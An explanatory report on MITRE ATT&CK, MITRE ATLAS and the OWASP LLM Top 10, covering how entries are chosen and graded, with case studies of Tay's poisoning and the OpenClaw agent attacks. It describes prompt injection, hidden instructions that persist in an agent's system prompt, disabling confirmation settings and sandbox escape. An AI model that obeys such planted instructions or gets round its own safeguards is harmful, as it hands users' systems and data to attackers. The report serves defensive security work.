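# Technique-level AI security vocabularies: MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP LLM Top 10 and catastrophic risk

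## What a technique-level vocabulary is

A technique-level vocabulary is a shared list of the methods attackers use against computer systems, with a name, a number and a description for each. The best known is MITRE ATT&CK, which the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, first released to the public in 2015. Later lists have largely followed its pattern, including ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Taxonomies of catastrophic AI risk instead list broad kinds of harm, such as biological weapons, large-scale cyber attack, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Judging whether anyone could build such a taxonomy the way MITRE built ATT&CK, from small units supported by real cases, first requires knowing what those units are and how MITRE chose them.

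### Why defenders wanted a common list

Security analysts often describe the same behaviour in different words. Portland State University's course page *Adversary Models* gives the example of one analyst using "lateral movement" where another uses "network pivot". Both phrases mean going from the first compromised machine to others on the same network. Two teams that describe the same intruder in different terms will struggle to tell from their reports that they have seen the same behaviour.

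In 2010 MITRE set up a research environment called FMX inside a working part of its corporate network. One team imitated real intruders and another tried to spot them, on the assumption that the intruder had already broken in. *MITRE ATT&CK*, the design paper by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018, revised March 2020), gives the main measure of success as how well the defenders detected documented adversary behaviour. Scoring this required a list of behaviours that both teams accepted. MITRE wrote the first version of the list, ATT&CK, in September 2013, mainly for Windows networks. The public release in May 2015 had 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

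Strom and colleagues deliberately made ATT&CK more detailed than broad attack models and less detailed than exploit databases. Broad models, such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, divide an attack into a few large stages. They help people understand the course of an attack, but a defender cannot tell from a stage which action to look for or which setting to change. Exploit databases are precise, since each exploit is working code that takes advantage of one particular fault, but they contain little about when or why an attacker would use that code. An ATT&CK entry is specific enough for a defender to match a sensor or control to it, and general enough to cover many pieces of malware.

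### Tactics, techniques, sub-techniques and procedures

A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an operation, such as gaining initial access or stealing credentials. A technique is a general method of reaching that goal. One technique for stealing credentials is OS Credential Dumping, copying passwords and similar secrets out of the operating system. A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. One sub-technique of OS Credential Dumping is reading the secrets from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins.

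A procedure is the particular way someone carried out a technique in a recorded case. The design paper's example is the hacking group APT28 using PowerShell, a scripting tool that comes with Windows, to inject code into the LSASS process and scrape its memory. That procedure involves three entries (PowerShell, process injection and LSASS memory). An analyst who records an incident in ATT&CK's terms therefore usually ends up with several entries.

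Tactics change slowly because attackers' goals do, but MITRE's staff have revised them several times. They separated Collection from Exfiltration once it became clear that gathering data and removing it happen at different moments and leave different traces. In 2019 they added Impact because ransomware and disk-wiping attacks had goals other than theft. In April 2026, according to the release notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), they split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. They added sub-techniques only in 2020. Before that, some techniques had grown very broad while others described one narrow trick, and users found the result hard to read. The hierarchy therefore partly reflects corrections the maintainers made after years of seeing how people used the list.

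### One entry, field by field

MITRE's *Phishing* (2020), last updated in May 2026, is an ordinary example of a technique entry. It opens with an identifier, T1566, and a tactic, Initial Access. It also lists the platforms on which the method works, including Windows, macOS, Linux and office software.

The description comes next and defines phishing as sending deceptive electronic messages to gain access to victims' systems. It covers both mass mailings and "spearphishing", which targets a chosen person, company or industry. It then lists variations: malicious attachments and links, messages over social media, forged senders, replies inserted into an existing email thread, and messages that persuade the victim to call a phone number. The entry has four sub-techniques.

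The entry's "Procedure Examples" section lists eleven recorded users of the technique: eight groups and three pieces of malware. Most have a line on what happened and references to published reports. For instance, the group MuddyWater sent phishing messages from an address that resembled a Microsoft support account.

The Phishing page has only eleven examples, even though phishing is common, because MITRE's analysts record a report under a sub-technique when it is specific enough and leave it off the parent page. The page for one sub-technique, Spearphishing Attachment, has about 150 examples. They include the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electric power companies, in which the Sandworm Team group first got into many office systems through Microsoft Office files sent by email. The number of examples on a page can therefore be a poor measure of how common a method is.

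The phishing entry then lists six mitigations: antivirus software, audits, network intrusion prevention, restrictions on web content, software configuration and user training. Each is a class of measure rather than a particular vendor's product. Under software configuration, for example, MITRE recommends email authentication, which checks whether a message really came from the domain it claims.

The last part of the phishing entry covers detection. It has one detection strategy, divided into six analytics that describe patterns to look for on different platforms. A typical one covers an Office document that starts another program and then opens an outbound network connection. Each event may not be suspicious on its own, so the analyst has to connect the logs. The entry includes no figures for how often phishing succeeds or what it costs.

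### How a technique gets in

The admission rule is looser than people sometimes suppose. Strom and colleagues write that ATT&CK's content is "largely drawn from publicly reported incidents", chiefly those involving persistent and well-organised groups. They then set out four grades of evidence:

- **Reported:** public sources describe real attackers using the method.
- **Reported, non-public:** the reports of use are private, but public sources show that the method exists.
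- **Underreported:** attackers are probably using the method, but the evidence is circumstantial or too sensitive to share.
- **Unreported:** no source, public or private, describes real use. New research by red teams, who attack systems with permission in order to test them, can enter at this grade.

MITRE's staff normally require that a method has been observed in use, but they can waive this test. If a method is underreported, they weigh the credibility of the source. If it is unreported, they judge how useful it would be and how likely attackers are to adopt it.

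The design paper's main reason for tying entries to incidents is that this limits the list to threats defenders are likely to meet and excludes theoretical methods that attackers would find too difficult or not worth the trouble. MITRE also originally wanted to measure detection of documented behaviour, and undocumented methods would have been no use for that. Open references let users check entries for themselves, and MITRE does not accept leaked or classified material for its records of groups and their methods.

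There are three reasons for the exceptions. Attackers pick up published research. There are fewer reports of persistent attackers on Linux and Mac systems than on Windows, so a strict rule would have left the Linux and Mac parts thin. And the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, so I think a method's absence from any list built on public reports is weak evidence that nobody is using it.

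MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* still lists public threat intelligence and incident reporting as the main source, supplemented by published research on new techniques when it is close to what attackers already do. MITRE's *ATT&CK Specification Overview* describes the current data format as a codified expression of the design paper.

The editors also consider whether a method differs from its neighbours in what it achieves, how attackers perform it, and how defenders detect or prevent it, so a method in real use may not get its own entry. Strom and colleagues explain that process injection, in which an attacker hides code by running it inside a legitimate program, earned its own entry because many groups use it and its central step is distinct. They concluded that SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a badly secured web form, belonged as a detail within a broader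 technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application, because attackers use it to get in through a software fault and its variants call for much the same detection and fixes.

The design paper also discusses systems, such as heating and ventilation controls in large buildings, for which there may be few reports of attackers, or no attackers at all. Strom and colleagues write that someone could still apply MITRE's method to these systems, but the resulting model might contain a good deal of theoretical or red-team material. They consider such a model valid and potentially useful, but would not call it ATT&CK. They would also not count a list of misinformation methods as ATT&CK, even if the methods have been observed in use, because its subject is not the compromise of computer networks.

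### Size and coverage

Version 20 came out on 13 October 2026. Its Enterprise domain, which covers corporate networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It also lists 178 groups and 44 mitigations. Version 19, released less than six months earlier, had 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques, so the list is now growing modestly. The 2015 release, with 96 techniques, is a poor baseline because it covered mostly Windows and came before sub-techniques existed.

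A fixed list of techniques lets an organisation measure its "coverage", the share of those techniques for which it has a detection, a control or a test. Security companies use coverage in their marketing, but Strom and colleagues warn against aiming for full coverage. Their example is ipconfig, a Windows program that displays network settings. Intruders run it to learn where they are, and ordinary users run it to diagnose a faulty connection. An alarm on every use would overwhelm analysts, while recording only ipconfig would miss an intruder who got the same details through PowerShell. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, also call the value of coverage as a security metric unclear, even though organisations increasingly judge their defences by it.

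Comparing cases is perhaps the better use of such a vocabulary. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used ATT&CK to code a year of investigations into attackers who used AI. Their results led them to question the assumption that technical sophistication, or the number of techniques someone uses, shows how dangerous that person is. They could question it because they had described the cases in the same terms.

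### Methods, flaws and weaknesses

Two other lists are often confused with ATT&CK. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a register of single flaws in particular products. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines each identifier as referring to one specific vulnerability. According to NIST (2022), the American standards agency, this lets two parties who use the same identifier be confident that they mean the same flaw. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists classes of weakness. MITRE defines a weakness as a condition in software, firmware, hardware or a service that could, in certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. The same weakness can occur in many products.

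One attack can involve all of these. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre connected with MITRE, links the flaw CVE-2017-11882 in Microsoft Office to the sub-technique Spearphishing Attachment. The attacker's method is to email a document that exploits the flaw when the victim opens it, which lets the attacker run code on the victim's machine. The flaw belongs to a wider class of mistakes in how programs handle memory.

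Each of these has a different remedy. A patch from Microsoft fixes only that flaw, and the attacker can then send a document that exploits another. Mail filtering and staff training work against the method, whichever flaw the document exploits. Better programming practice reduces the whole class of mistakes in future products. Anyone proposing an "ATT&CK for" a new field needs to decide which of these to list, because a list of weaknesses would serve different readers from a list of attackers' methods.

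OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, publishes a ranked list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. A "risk" is a looser unit than a technique, since it can be an attack method, a weakness or the resulting harm. The list is short because it is meant to help development teams decide where to start. ATT&CK's matrix groups techniques by tactic and does not rank them by importance.

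### Three terms for AI systems

Prompt injection is input that makes a language model act against its developer's intent, whether a user types it or someone hides it in material the model reads. For example, a job applicant might use white text on a white page to instruct the employer's screening model to recommend him. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot in its initial scenarios for exercises that imitate attacks on AI systems.

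An agent is an AI system that, besides producing text, uses tools to take actions over many steps. An example is an assistant that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and issues the refund. Version 20 of ATT&CK added prompt injection and the theft of information through AI agents, as 三村 (2026) reported for a Japanese security news site in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*.

A threat model states who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and against what. For example, a fraudster emails a company an invoice with hidden instructions, the company's payment agent reads it, and the agent sends money to the fraudster's account. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommends that a team first draw how data moves through its system and mark the parts whose failure would defeat the system's purpose, and only then search ATT&CK for techniques that might work against those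 parts. The vocabulary supplies candidate steps, but the team still has to work out who would take them, in what order, and whether the attack would succeed.

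## How MITRE ATLAS records attacks on AI systems

MITRE ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, keeps ATT&CK's hierarchy of tactics, techniques and sub-techniques. It also includes case studies, each of which describes one attack as a sequence of techniques. Some case studies record real incidents, while others record exercises in which researchers attacked a system to show that it was possible.

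MITRE deliberately includes both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups in ATLAS, and its fact sheet (MITRE, 2023) treats both as ordinary sources of evidence. ATT&CK's editors normally want to see a method in real use and accept red-team findings as an exception. A stricter rule would probably have left ATLAS with very few entries in its early years, when few people had reported attacks on AI.

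### Growth since 2020

ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix ("ML" is machine learning), which MITRE, Microsoft and several other organisations published in October 2020. MITRE's log of ATLAS releases begins in June 2021. Attacks in those years usually targeted classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. One example is a malware scanner that decides whether a file is dangerous. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release notes announce two new case studies, one on backdoors in the models inside mobile apps and one on confusing the neural networks in antimalware software. From that release on, technique pages also showed examples from case study steps, so readers could go from a technique to its recorded uses.

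The creation dates in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the July 2026 edition of the catalogue's data file, show when the catalogue began to cover other kinds of system. The entries on prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) date from October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. A large batch from March 2025 deals partly with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and passes them to the model with the user's question. Most of the early entries on agents date from September 2025. MITRE wrote those with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents.

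The table gives the size of ATLAS at three dates. The first two rows come from MITRE's release notes. The third comes from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide that credits its figures to MITRE's changelog.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |

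The July 2026 file has 77 techniques and 66 sub-techniques with numbers up to AML.T0090. Its cross-references go up to at least AML.T0115, so the full catalogue is larger than these counts. The highest number doesn't give the total because the sequence has gaps.

Secondary sources often count sub-techniques as techniques. EC-Council, a training and certification body, credits ATLAS with 170 techniques and 57 case studies. The 170 almost certainly includes sub-techniques, since the combined total was already 140 in November 2025. Vectra AI counts 14 new "techniques" from the work with Zenity, while MITRE's note on that release lists seven new techniques and eight new sub-techniques. The distinction affects comparisons with ATT&CK. In November 2025, ATLAS had 84 techniques, a little over a third of the 227 in ATT&CK's current Enterprise domain.

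### The sixteen tactics

The data file links 14 of the 16 tactics to a tactic in ATT&CK. MITRE has mostly kept the ATT&CK name and changed what the attacker is after:

- **Reconnaissance:** learning how the victim uses AI, for example from papers its researchers have published.
- **Resource Development:** getting what the attack needs, such as computing power, accounts or a public copy of a similar model.
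- **Initial Access:** gaining a first foothold in the AI system.
- **Execution:** running malicious code, which may sit inside a model file.
- **Persistence:** keeping the foothold. An attacker can leave behind poisoned training data or an altered model where an ordinary intruder would leave malware.
- **Privilege Escalation:** gaining higher permissions.
- **Defense Evasion:** avoiding detection, including by security software that itself runs on AI.
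- **Credential Access:** stealing passwords and account names.
- **Discovery:** finding out what the victim's AI environment contains.
- **Lateral Movement:** going from one part of that environment to another, such as a store of models or a training pipeline. MITRE mentions agents as attractive targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user.
- **Collection:** gathering models, data and other material worth stealing.
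- **Command and Control:** sending orders to AI systems the attacker has compromised.
- **Exfiltration:** getting the stolen material out.
- **Impact:** manipulating, interrupting or destroying the system, or eroding people's confidence in it.

AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging have no ATT&CK counterpart. An ordinary intruder has to get into a machine before doing anything to it, but anyone with an account can send inputs to a commercial model and read the outputs, which is enough for some attacks. AI Model Access therefore covers every degree of contact with a model, from knowing all its internals to only being able to change the physical scene that a camera records for it.

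AI Attack Staging covers preparation for an attack. A typical product is adversarial data, an input changed so slightly that a person notices nothing but the model gets it wrong. Suppose an attacker wants to fool an image classifier but can only query it. The attacker sends it many images, saves the answers, and trains a second model to give the same answers. ATLAS lists this as Train Proxy via Replication. The attacker has full access to the copy and can calculate which small changes to an image will make it fail (White-Box Optimization). The attacker then submits the altered image to the original (Black-Box Transfer). If the copy is close enough, the original fails too. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this work offline, which makes it difficult to mitigate. The victim sees only the queries, which may look ordinary.

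The ATLAS data file includes both lateral movement and command and control. Some secondary pages say ATLAS omits them, which may well have been true when those pages were written. In October 2021 ATLAS had 16 tactics, including all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK. MITRE then seems to have gradually replaced these 14 with versions written for AI. The file dates ten of the adapted tactics to January 2022, Privilege Escalation and Credential Access to October 2023, Command and Control to April 2024, and Lateral Movement to October 2025.

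Because ATLAS adapts ATT&CK's list, keeping the two consistent takes continuing work. In July 2026, three months after ATT&CK's editors split the Defense Evasion tactic, ATLAS still had it as a single tactic. Someone who uses both catalogues to describe the same intrusion now has to reconcile their different treatments of Defense Evasion.

### What an entry contains

Each ATLAS technique has a number, a name, a description and the dates on which MITRE created and last changed it. It also has one or more "platforms": predictive AI (such as classifiers), generative AI, agentic AI, and "Enterprise" for ordinary company systems. If ATT&CK has a close equivalent, the entry links to it. LLM Prompt Injection, AML.T0051, applies to generative and agentic AI. It has three sub-techniques: direct injection, where the attacker types the prompt; indirect injection, where the prompt reaches the model through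 another source; and Triggered, which covers prompts that stay inactive until a user's action or a system event activates them.

ATLAS entries contain few references, unlike ATT&CK's page on phishing. Only nine of the 143 techniques and sub-techniques up to AML.T0090 have anything in their reference field. The evidence for the others has to come from the case studies, so a reader who doubts an entry has to find and judge the cases that used it.

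### Three levels of maturity

In September 2025 MITRE added a field for "technique maturity", which it defines as the level of evidence behind a technique's use:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system.

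ATLAS rates Infer Training Data Membership as Feasible. In this technique, an attacker studies a model's outputs to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's, was in the training data. ATLAS rates LLM Prompt Self-Replication as Demonstrated. Here, a prompt makes a model copy the prompt into its output, from which it can spread to other models. ATLAS rates embedding malware in a model file as Realized.

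ATT&CK's editors also grade evidence, but they use the grades to decide what to admit, whereas ATLAS prints the grade on the entry. Users of the website can filter the matrix by level. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents this as a way to prioritise between emerging and mature threats. The levels reflect only the evidence, so one incident is enough for Realized, however little harm it did, and a technique can stay at Feasible for years because nobody has reported its use.

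The next table counts the levels in the July 2026 file for entries up to AML.T0090; higher numbers mostly belong to newer entries. It also divides the techniques by whether MITRE links them to an ATT&CK equivalent.

| Entries up to AML.T0090 | Realized | Demonstrated | Feasible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 37 | 36 | 4 | 77 |
| Techniques with an ATT&CK link | 15 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
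| Techniques without one | 22 | 30 | 4 | 56 |
| Sub-techniques | 20 | 35 | 11 | 66 |

Nearly half the techniques are Realized, even though the catalogue also accepts demonstrations. Many of the Realized techniques are conventional hacking, however. In real incidents, attackers have used 71% of the techniques linked to ATT&CK and 39% of the others. The linked techniques include Valid Accounts (logging in with someone else's credentials) and Phishing, which criminals used long before their targets had AI systems. The gap between conventional and AI-specific techniques is probably wider than these figures show, because a few unlinked techniques, such as Reverse Shell, are also conventional.

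The file records even less real use of techniques specific to AI agents. Of the five techniques up to AML.T0090 that apply only to agentic AI, one is marked Realized. In that technique, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, a tool that an agent uses sends private data to the attacker. Elsewhere in the file, MITRE cites a real case of this, in which attackers used a poisoned tool server to steal users' private data.

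Some labels don't seem to fit their definitions. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing is rated Feasible, the lowest level, although MITRE's description cites a series of real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. Perhaps MITRE's staff based the rating on ATLAS's own case studies and had not yet written one that used this entry, which MITRE created in April 2026. Or they may not count a fraud against a finance department as an attack on an AI-enabled system. That would explain why the entry isn't rated Realized, given that level's wording, but Feasible would still seem odd.

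ATLAS has two entries for obtaining a model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. It labels Extract LLM System Prompt as Feasible and a sub-technique for discovering the system prompt as Demonstrated. MITRE describes the prompt as property worth stealing in the first entry and as information for planning an attack in the second. An analyst who filtered out Feasible entries would lose the extraction technique but keep the discovery sub-technique.

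These few entries, out of 143, do not change the overall pattern, but they show that a single label is weak evidence on its own.

### Tay, 2016

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to pick up its way of talking from the people who wrote to it. Users, many of them from the message board 4chan, coordinated to send it racist and abusive messages. Tay began to post similar material to other people, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours and apologised.

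In ATLAS's terms the attack has four steps:

1. **AI-Enabled Product or Service** (tactic: AI Model Access). The attackers wrote to Tay on Twitter, as any user could.
2. **AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data** (Initial Access). Tay learned from its conversations, so anyone who talked to it was supplying training data.
3. **Training Data Poisoning** (Persistence). The attackers repeated the abuse until it skewed what Tay had to learn from. They also used a "repeat after me" command, which made Tay say whatever they typed.
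4. **Erode AI Model Integrity** (Impact). Tay's output became so offensive that Microsoft could not keep it running.

The July 2026 file lists all four at the Realized level. The attackers had no stolen password and exploited no coding error of the kind that gets a CVE number, so a security team looking for an intrusion would have found only customers using the product. ATLAS can still describe the attack, largely because MITRE made model access a separate tactic.

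The four steps don't record how many people took part, how many messages they needed or how Tay learned, which affects which techniques belong in the sequence. When Tay repeated a user's words in response to "repeat after me", its training data didn't have to change. Training Data Poisoning applies only to what Tay said later because of what it had learned. An engineer trying to prevent a similar incident would need to know how much of the output came from each source, since removing the command would address only the repeated text, and the rest would require screening what the system learns from.

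### OpenClaw, 2026

OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is a personal AI assistant that people run on their own devices and talk to through the chat services they already use. It can make decisions and carry out tasks across a user's systems without continuous human oversight. In late January and early February 2026, security researchers disclosed a series of attacks on it. MITRE (2026) investigated four of them and recorded them as case studies AML.CS0048 to AML.CS0051.

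AML.CS0050, dated 1 February 2026, shows how one click on a link could give an attacker control of the victim's computer. MITRE's summary of the attack matches several techniques in the catalogue:

1. **User Execution: Malicious Link** (Execution). The victim, who has OpenClaw running, clicks a link to a web page that the attacker has prepared. The page makes the victim's browser send requests to OpenClaw's gateway, the local program through which users control the agent. Security engineers call this cross-site request forgery. ATLAS's entry on malicious links describes the weakness behind it: an agent that does not check which website a connection comes from will accept connections from all of them.
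2. **Modify AI Agent Configuration** (Defense Evasion). The attacker can now change the agent's settings and turns off the one that asks the user to confirm actions.
3. **Escape to Host** (Privilege Escalation). Further changes let the agent's commands run outside the sandbox, the closed-off environment that should contain them.
4. **Command and Scripting Interpreter** (Execution). The attacker runs shell commands directly on the victim's machine.

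The sequence takes milliseconds. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-25253. Knowing the sequence of techniques is useful even after the flaw is patched, because other agents may also accept unverified connections or let a remote party rewrite their safety settings. Modify AI Agent Configuration is the only step specific to AI, and a security analyst in 2010 would have recognised the others.

MITRE's report pairs techniques with mitigations, such as restricting the tools an agent may use on untrusted data or requiring a person to approve certain actions. It lists no mitigations for Malicious Link, Modify AI Agent Configuration and Escape to Host, the first three steps of the one-click attack, and marks them "Still Under Investigation". A defender who read the report in February would have learned how the attack worked but, apart from the patch, very little about how to stop similar attacks.

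AML.CS0051, from 3 February, depends more on the language model itself. Researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, hid instructions on a web page and formatted them with the control markers that OpenClaw uses to structure its own prompts. When the agent read the page, the model treated the text as genuine and called a tool that runs commands without restriction. The resulting script added the attacker's instructions to the agent's future system prompts. The attacker could then send new instructions from a remote server, and the victim's assistant would carry them out.

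In the first of the two other cases, AML.CS0048, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet, read credentials for connected services from a configuration file, and used the chat window to gain full control of the agent's container. In the second, AML.CS0049, researchers uploaded an add-on containing a malicious prompt to a public registry. They also exploited weaknesses in the registry's API to make the add-on look popular, with more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.

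MITRE calls these "critical incidents", but says researchers carried out all four. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a copy of the ATLAS record for AML.CS0048, lists the case as an exercise with ten steps and ten techniques. The four cases therefore support the label Demonstrated but not, on their own, Realized. They show that OpenClaw was badly exposed, but not whether criminals were exploiting it.

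MITRE's staff overlaid the four attack sequences in a graph to find the techniques that recurred. These were direct and indirect prompt injection, invoking the agent's tools, and changing its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls them "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". But four cases are a small sample, and they come from researchers, who choose what to try partly because it will interest other researchers. The recurring techniques are sensible places to put a defence, since blocking one would break several known attacks, but they are poor evidence of what attackers generally do.

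The report also announces seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but then describes all the techniques as mature because people have demonstrated or realized them elsewhere. Both statements can be true only if "unique" means something like "new to ATLAS". That reading is also more useful, because a technique that worked on only one product would hardly belong in a general catalogue.

### How an entry gets in

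Anyone can propose a technique, a mitigation or a case study through the ATLAS website. The September 2025 release included a case study that a user had submitted. Companies that do not want to describe an attack publicly can report it through a separate incident-sharing database, which MITRE's 2023 fact sheet says is meant for protected or anonymised reporting. The fact sheet also gives an example of what outside submissions can contribute, a case in which attackers deceived a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system and caused losses of more than $77 million.

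Much of the recent growth comes from a more organised source, the Secure AI project, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense set up in 2024 so that its member companies could work on ATLAS together. Cunningham and Dotter, who describe the phase that ended with the April 2026 release, credit the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. For comparison, the whole catalogue had 33 case studies in September 2025. The project also improved the process for outside submissions and moved ATLAS to monthly releases, whereas MITRE's log for the first half of 2024 has entries only for January and March.

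Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations. Five are banks, including JPMorganChase and Lloyds, and four are security companies, such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet. Microsoft, Siemens, Verizon Business and the hospital group HCA Healthcare also took part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list. Most of the organisations buy AI systems or protect the buyers, so they presumably contribute information about attacks on companies that use AI. They are well placed to notice a poisoned add-on, but have much less reason to record what goes wrong inside a laboratory that trains models.

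Even a monthly schedule was too slow for OpenClaw, and the project helped MITRE produce its first "rapid response" report. The four cases date from 25 January to 3 February 2026, and MITRE published its analysis on 9 February. Two of the sub-techniques relevant to these attacks, Malicious Link and Poisoned AI Agent Tool, have a creation date of 30 January in the data file, so MITRE's staff were adding entries while researchers were still publishing attacks.

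The speed led to some inconsistencies. One technique is "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application" in the report but "Prompt Infiltration" in the July file. The report listed all forms of prompt injection as Demonstrated. By July, the file listed the general technique and its direct form as Realized, and the indirect and triggered forms still as Demonstrated. MITRE describes the OpenClaw report as the first of a series on agentic systems and asks readers to send corrections and new cases.

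## How OWASP ranks the risks of applications built on language models

A developer with a month to secure a customer-service chatbot doesn't have time to work through the more than 100 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS. OWASP's Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications lists ten broad risks to start from, with explanations, attack scenarios and countermeasures (OWASP, 2026).

The format comes from web security, where OWASP has published a Top 10 for applications since 2003. One purpose of that list, according to Splunk's *The OWASP Top 10 Explained*, is to help people secure their applications by explaining the most common vulnerabilities. OWASP's lists have no legal force, but Respan, a company that sells security testing for AI agents, says auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. A supplier may well have to explain in a customer's questionnaire how it handles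 each risk on the list.

Respan's guide also explains why the web list fits language models badly. Web developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database its command and the user's input separately, so the database can't run the input as a command. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents as a single stream of text, in which nothing reliably separates instructions from data. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that three years ago prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, a problem developers could largely avoid with enough care, but he no longer believes this.

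### Three editions

Wilson says the risks were purely theoretical when OWASP made the first list in 2023. MITRE built ATT&CK mostly from reported incidents, but OWASP's contributors published their best judgement first and didn't have enough incidents to compare it with until three years later.

The second edition, labelled 2025, is dated 18 November 2024. Sources date the third to either 3 or 4 August 2026. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a guide on a Taiwanese site for IT workers, found both dates on OWASP's own website. Meanwhile, the project's main page still presented the 2025 list as the latest.

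The table gives the 2026 list and each entry's place in the earlier editions, where some entries had other names.

| 2026 | Entry | What can go wrong | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend | 1 (no change) | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data gets out through answers, logs or other channels | 2 (no change) | 6 |
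| 3 | Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs, and does damage with them | 6 (up 3) | 8 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or add-on from outside contains something harmful or isn't what its supplier claims | 3 (down 1) | 5 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts the model, or the data it learns from or looks up | 4 (down 1) | 3 |
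| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, slows the service or lets someone copy the model | 10 (up 4) | 4 |
| 7 | Misinformation | A person or program acts on a false but believable answer | 9 (up 2) | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | Someone extracts instructions or tool descriptions that the application gives the model out of users' sight | 7 (down 1) | none |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Someone exploits the search system that finds material for the model by similarity of meaning | 8 (down 1) | none |
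| 10 | Improper Output Handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it | 5 (down 5) | 2 |

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, calls Excessive Agency the biggest climb, but Unbounded Consumption rose one place more.

Comparisons between editions are rough because OWASP keeps changing what the entries cover. In 2025 it broadened the 2023 entry Model Denial of Service into Unbounded Consumption to include what Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* calls "denial of wallet", where attackers run up the victim's computing bill without necessarily taking the service down. Unbounded Consumption also absorbed Model Theft. OWASP divided Insecure Plugin Design between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain, and turned Overreliance, which was about users who trust a model too much, into Misinformation, which is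 about the output itself.

In 2026 OWASP renamed System Prompt Leakage as Hidden Context Exposure and widened it to cover everything an application gives the model without showing the user. It added no new categories. For example, it put instructions hidden in images or audio under Prompt Injection, and insecure code written by coding assistants under Improper Output Handling. According to Respan, OWASP did this because thin new categories would have fragmented the list. Improper Output Handling fell five places despite its broader scope, which might have been expected to attract more votes and incidents.

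An entry's number is also its rank, so it can change between editions. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and means Unbounded Consumption in 2026, which makes a test report that mentions "LLM06" without a year ambiguous. ATT&CK's numbers don't depend on rank, and T1566 refers to phishing however important phishing becomes. OWASP's 2026 edition has an appendix that matches the ten entries to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, according to an SC Media article produced with OWASP.

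### Combining a vote with incident records

Practitioners ranked the risks in the first two editions by judgement alone. For the third, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, then built classifiers to sort them by type of risk. The classifiers sorted 6,639 of the records (86%), and the rest had too little detail. The final ranking gave a weight of 75% to a vote by hundreds of practitioners and 25% to the incidents.

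The project leads gave the vote more weight because they see the list as a consensus product. They didn't want "one noisy year of data" to overturn the judgement of people who do the work (quoted in Help Net Security, *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, 2026). They think the incident data's one-quarter weight is still enough to move an entry up or down a tier when the data differs sharply from the votes.

This caution is justified because vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in named products. If a company discovers that strangers can manipulate a chatbot it built for itself and quietly rewrites it, the incident will probably never be recorded. The records also don't show how many applications were exposed, so nobody can tell whether 500 incidents of one kind happened among a thousand applications or a million. OWASP's web list, by contrast, draws on data from more than 2.8 million applications,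 which lets analysts estimate how common a weakness is.

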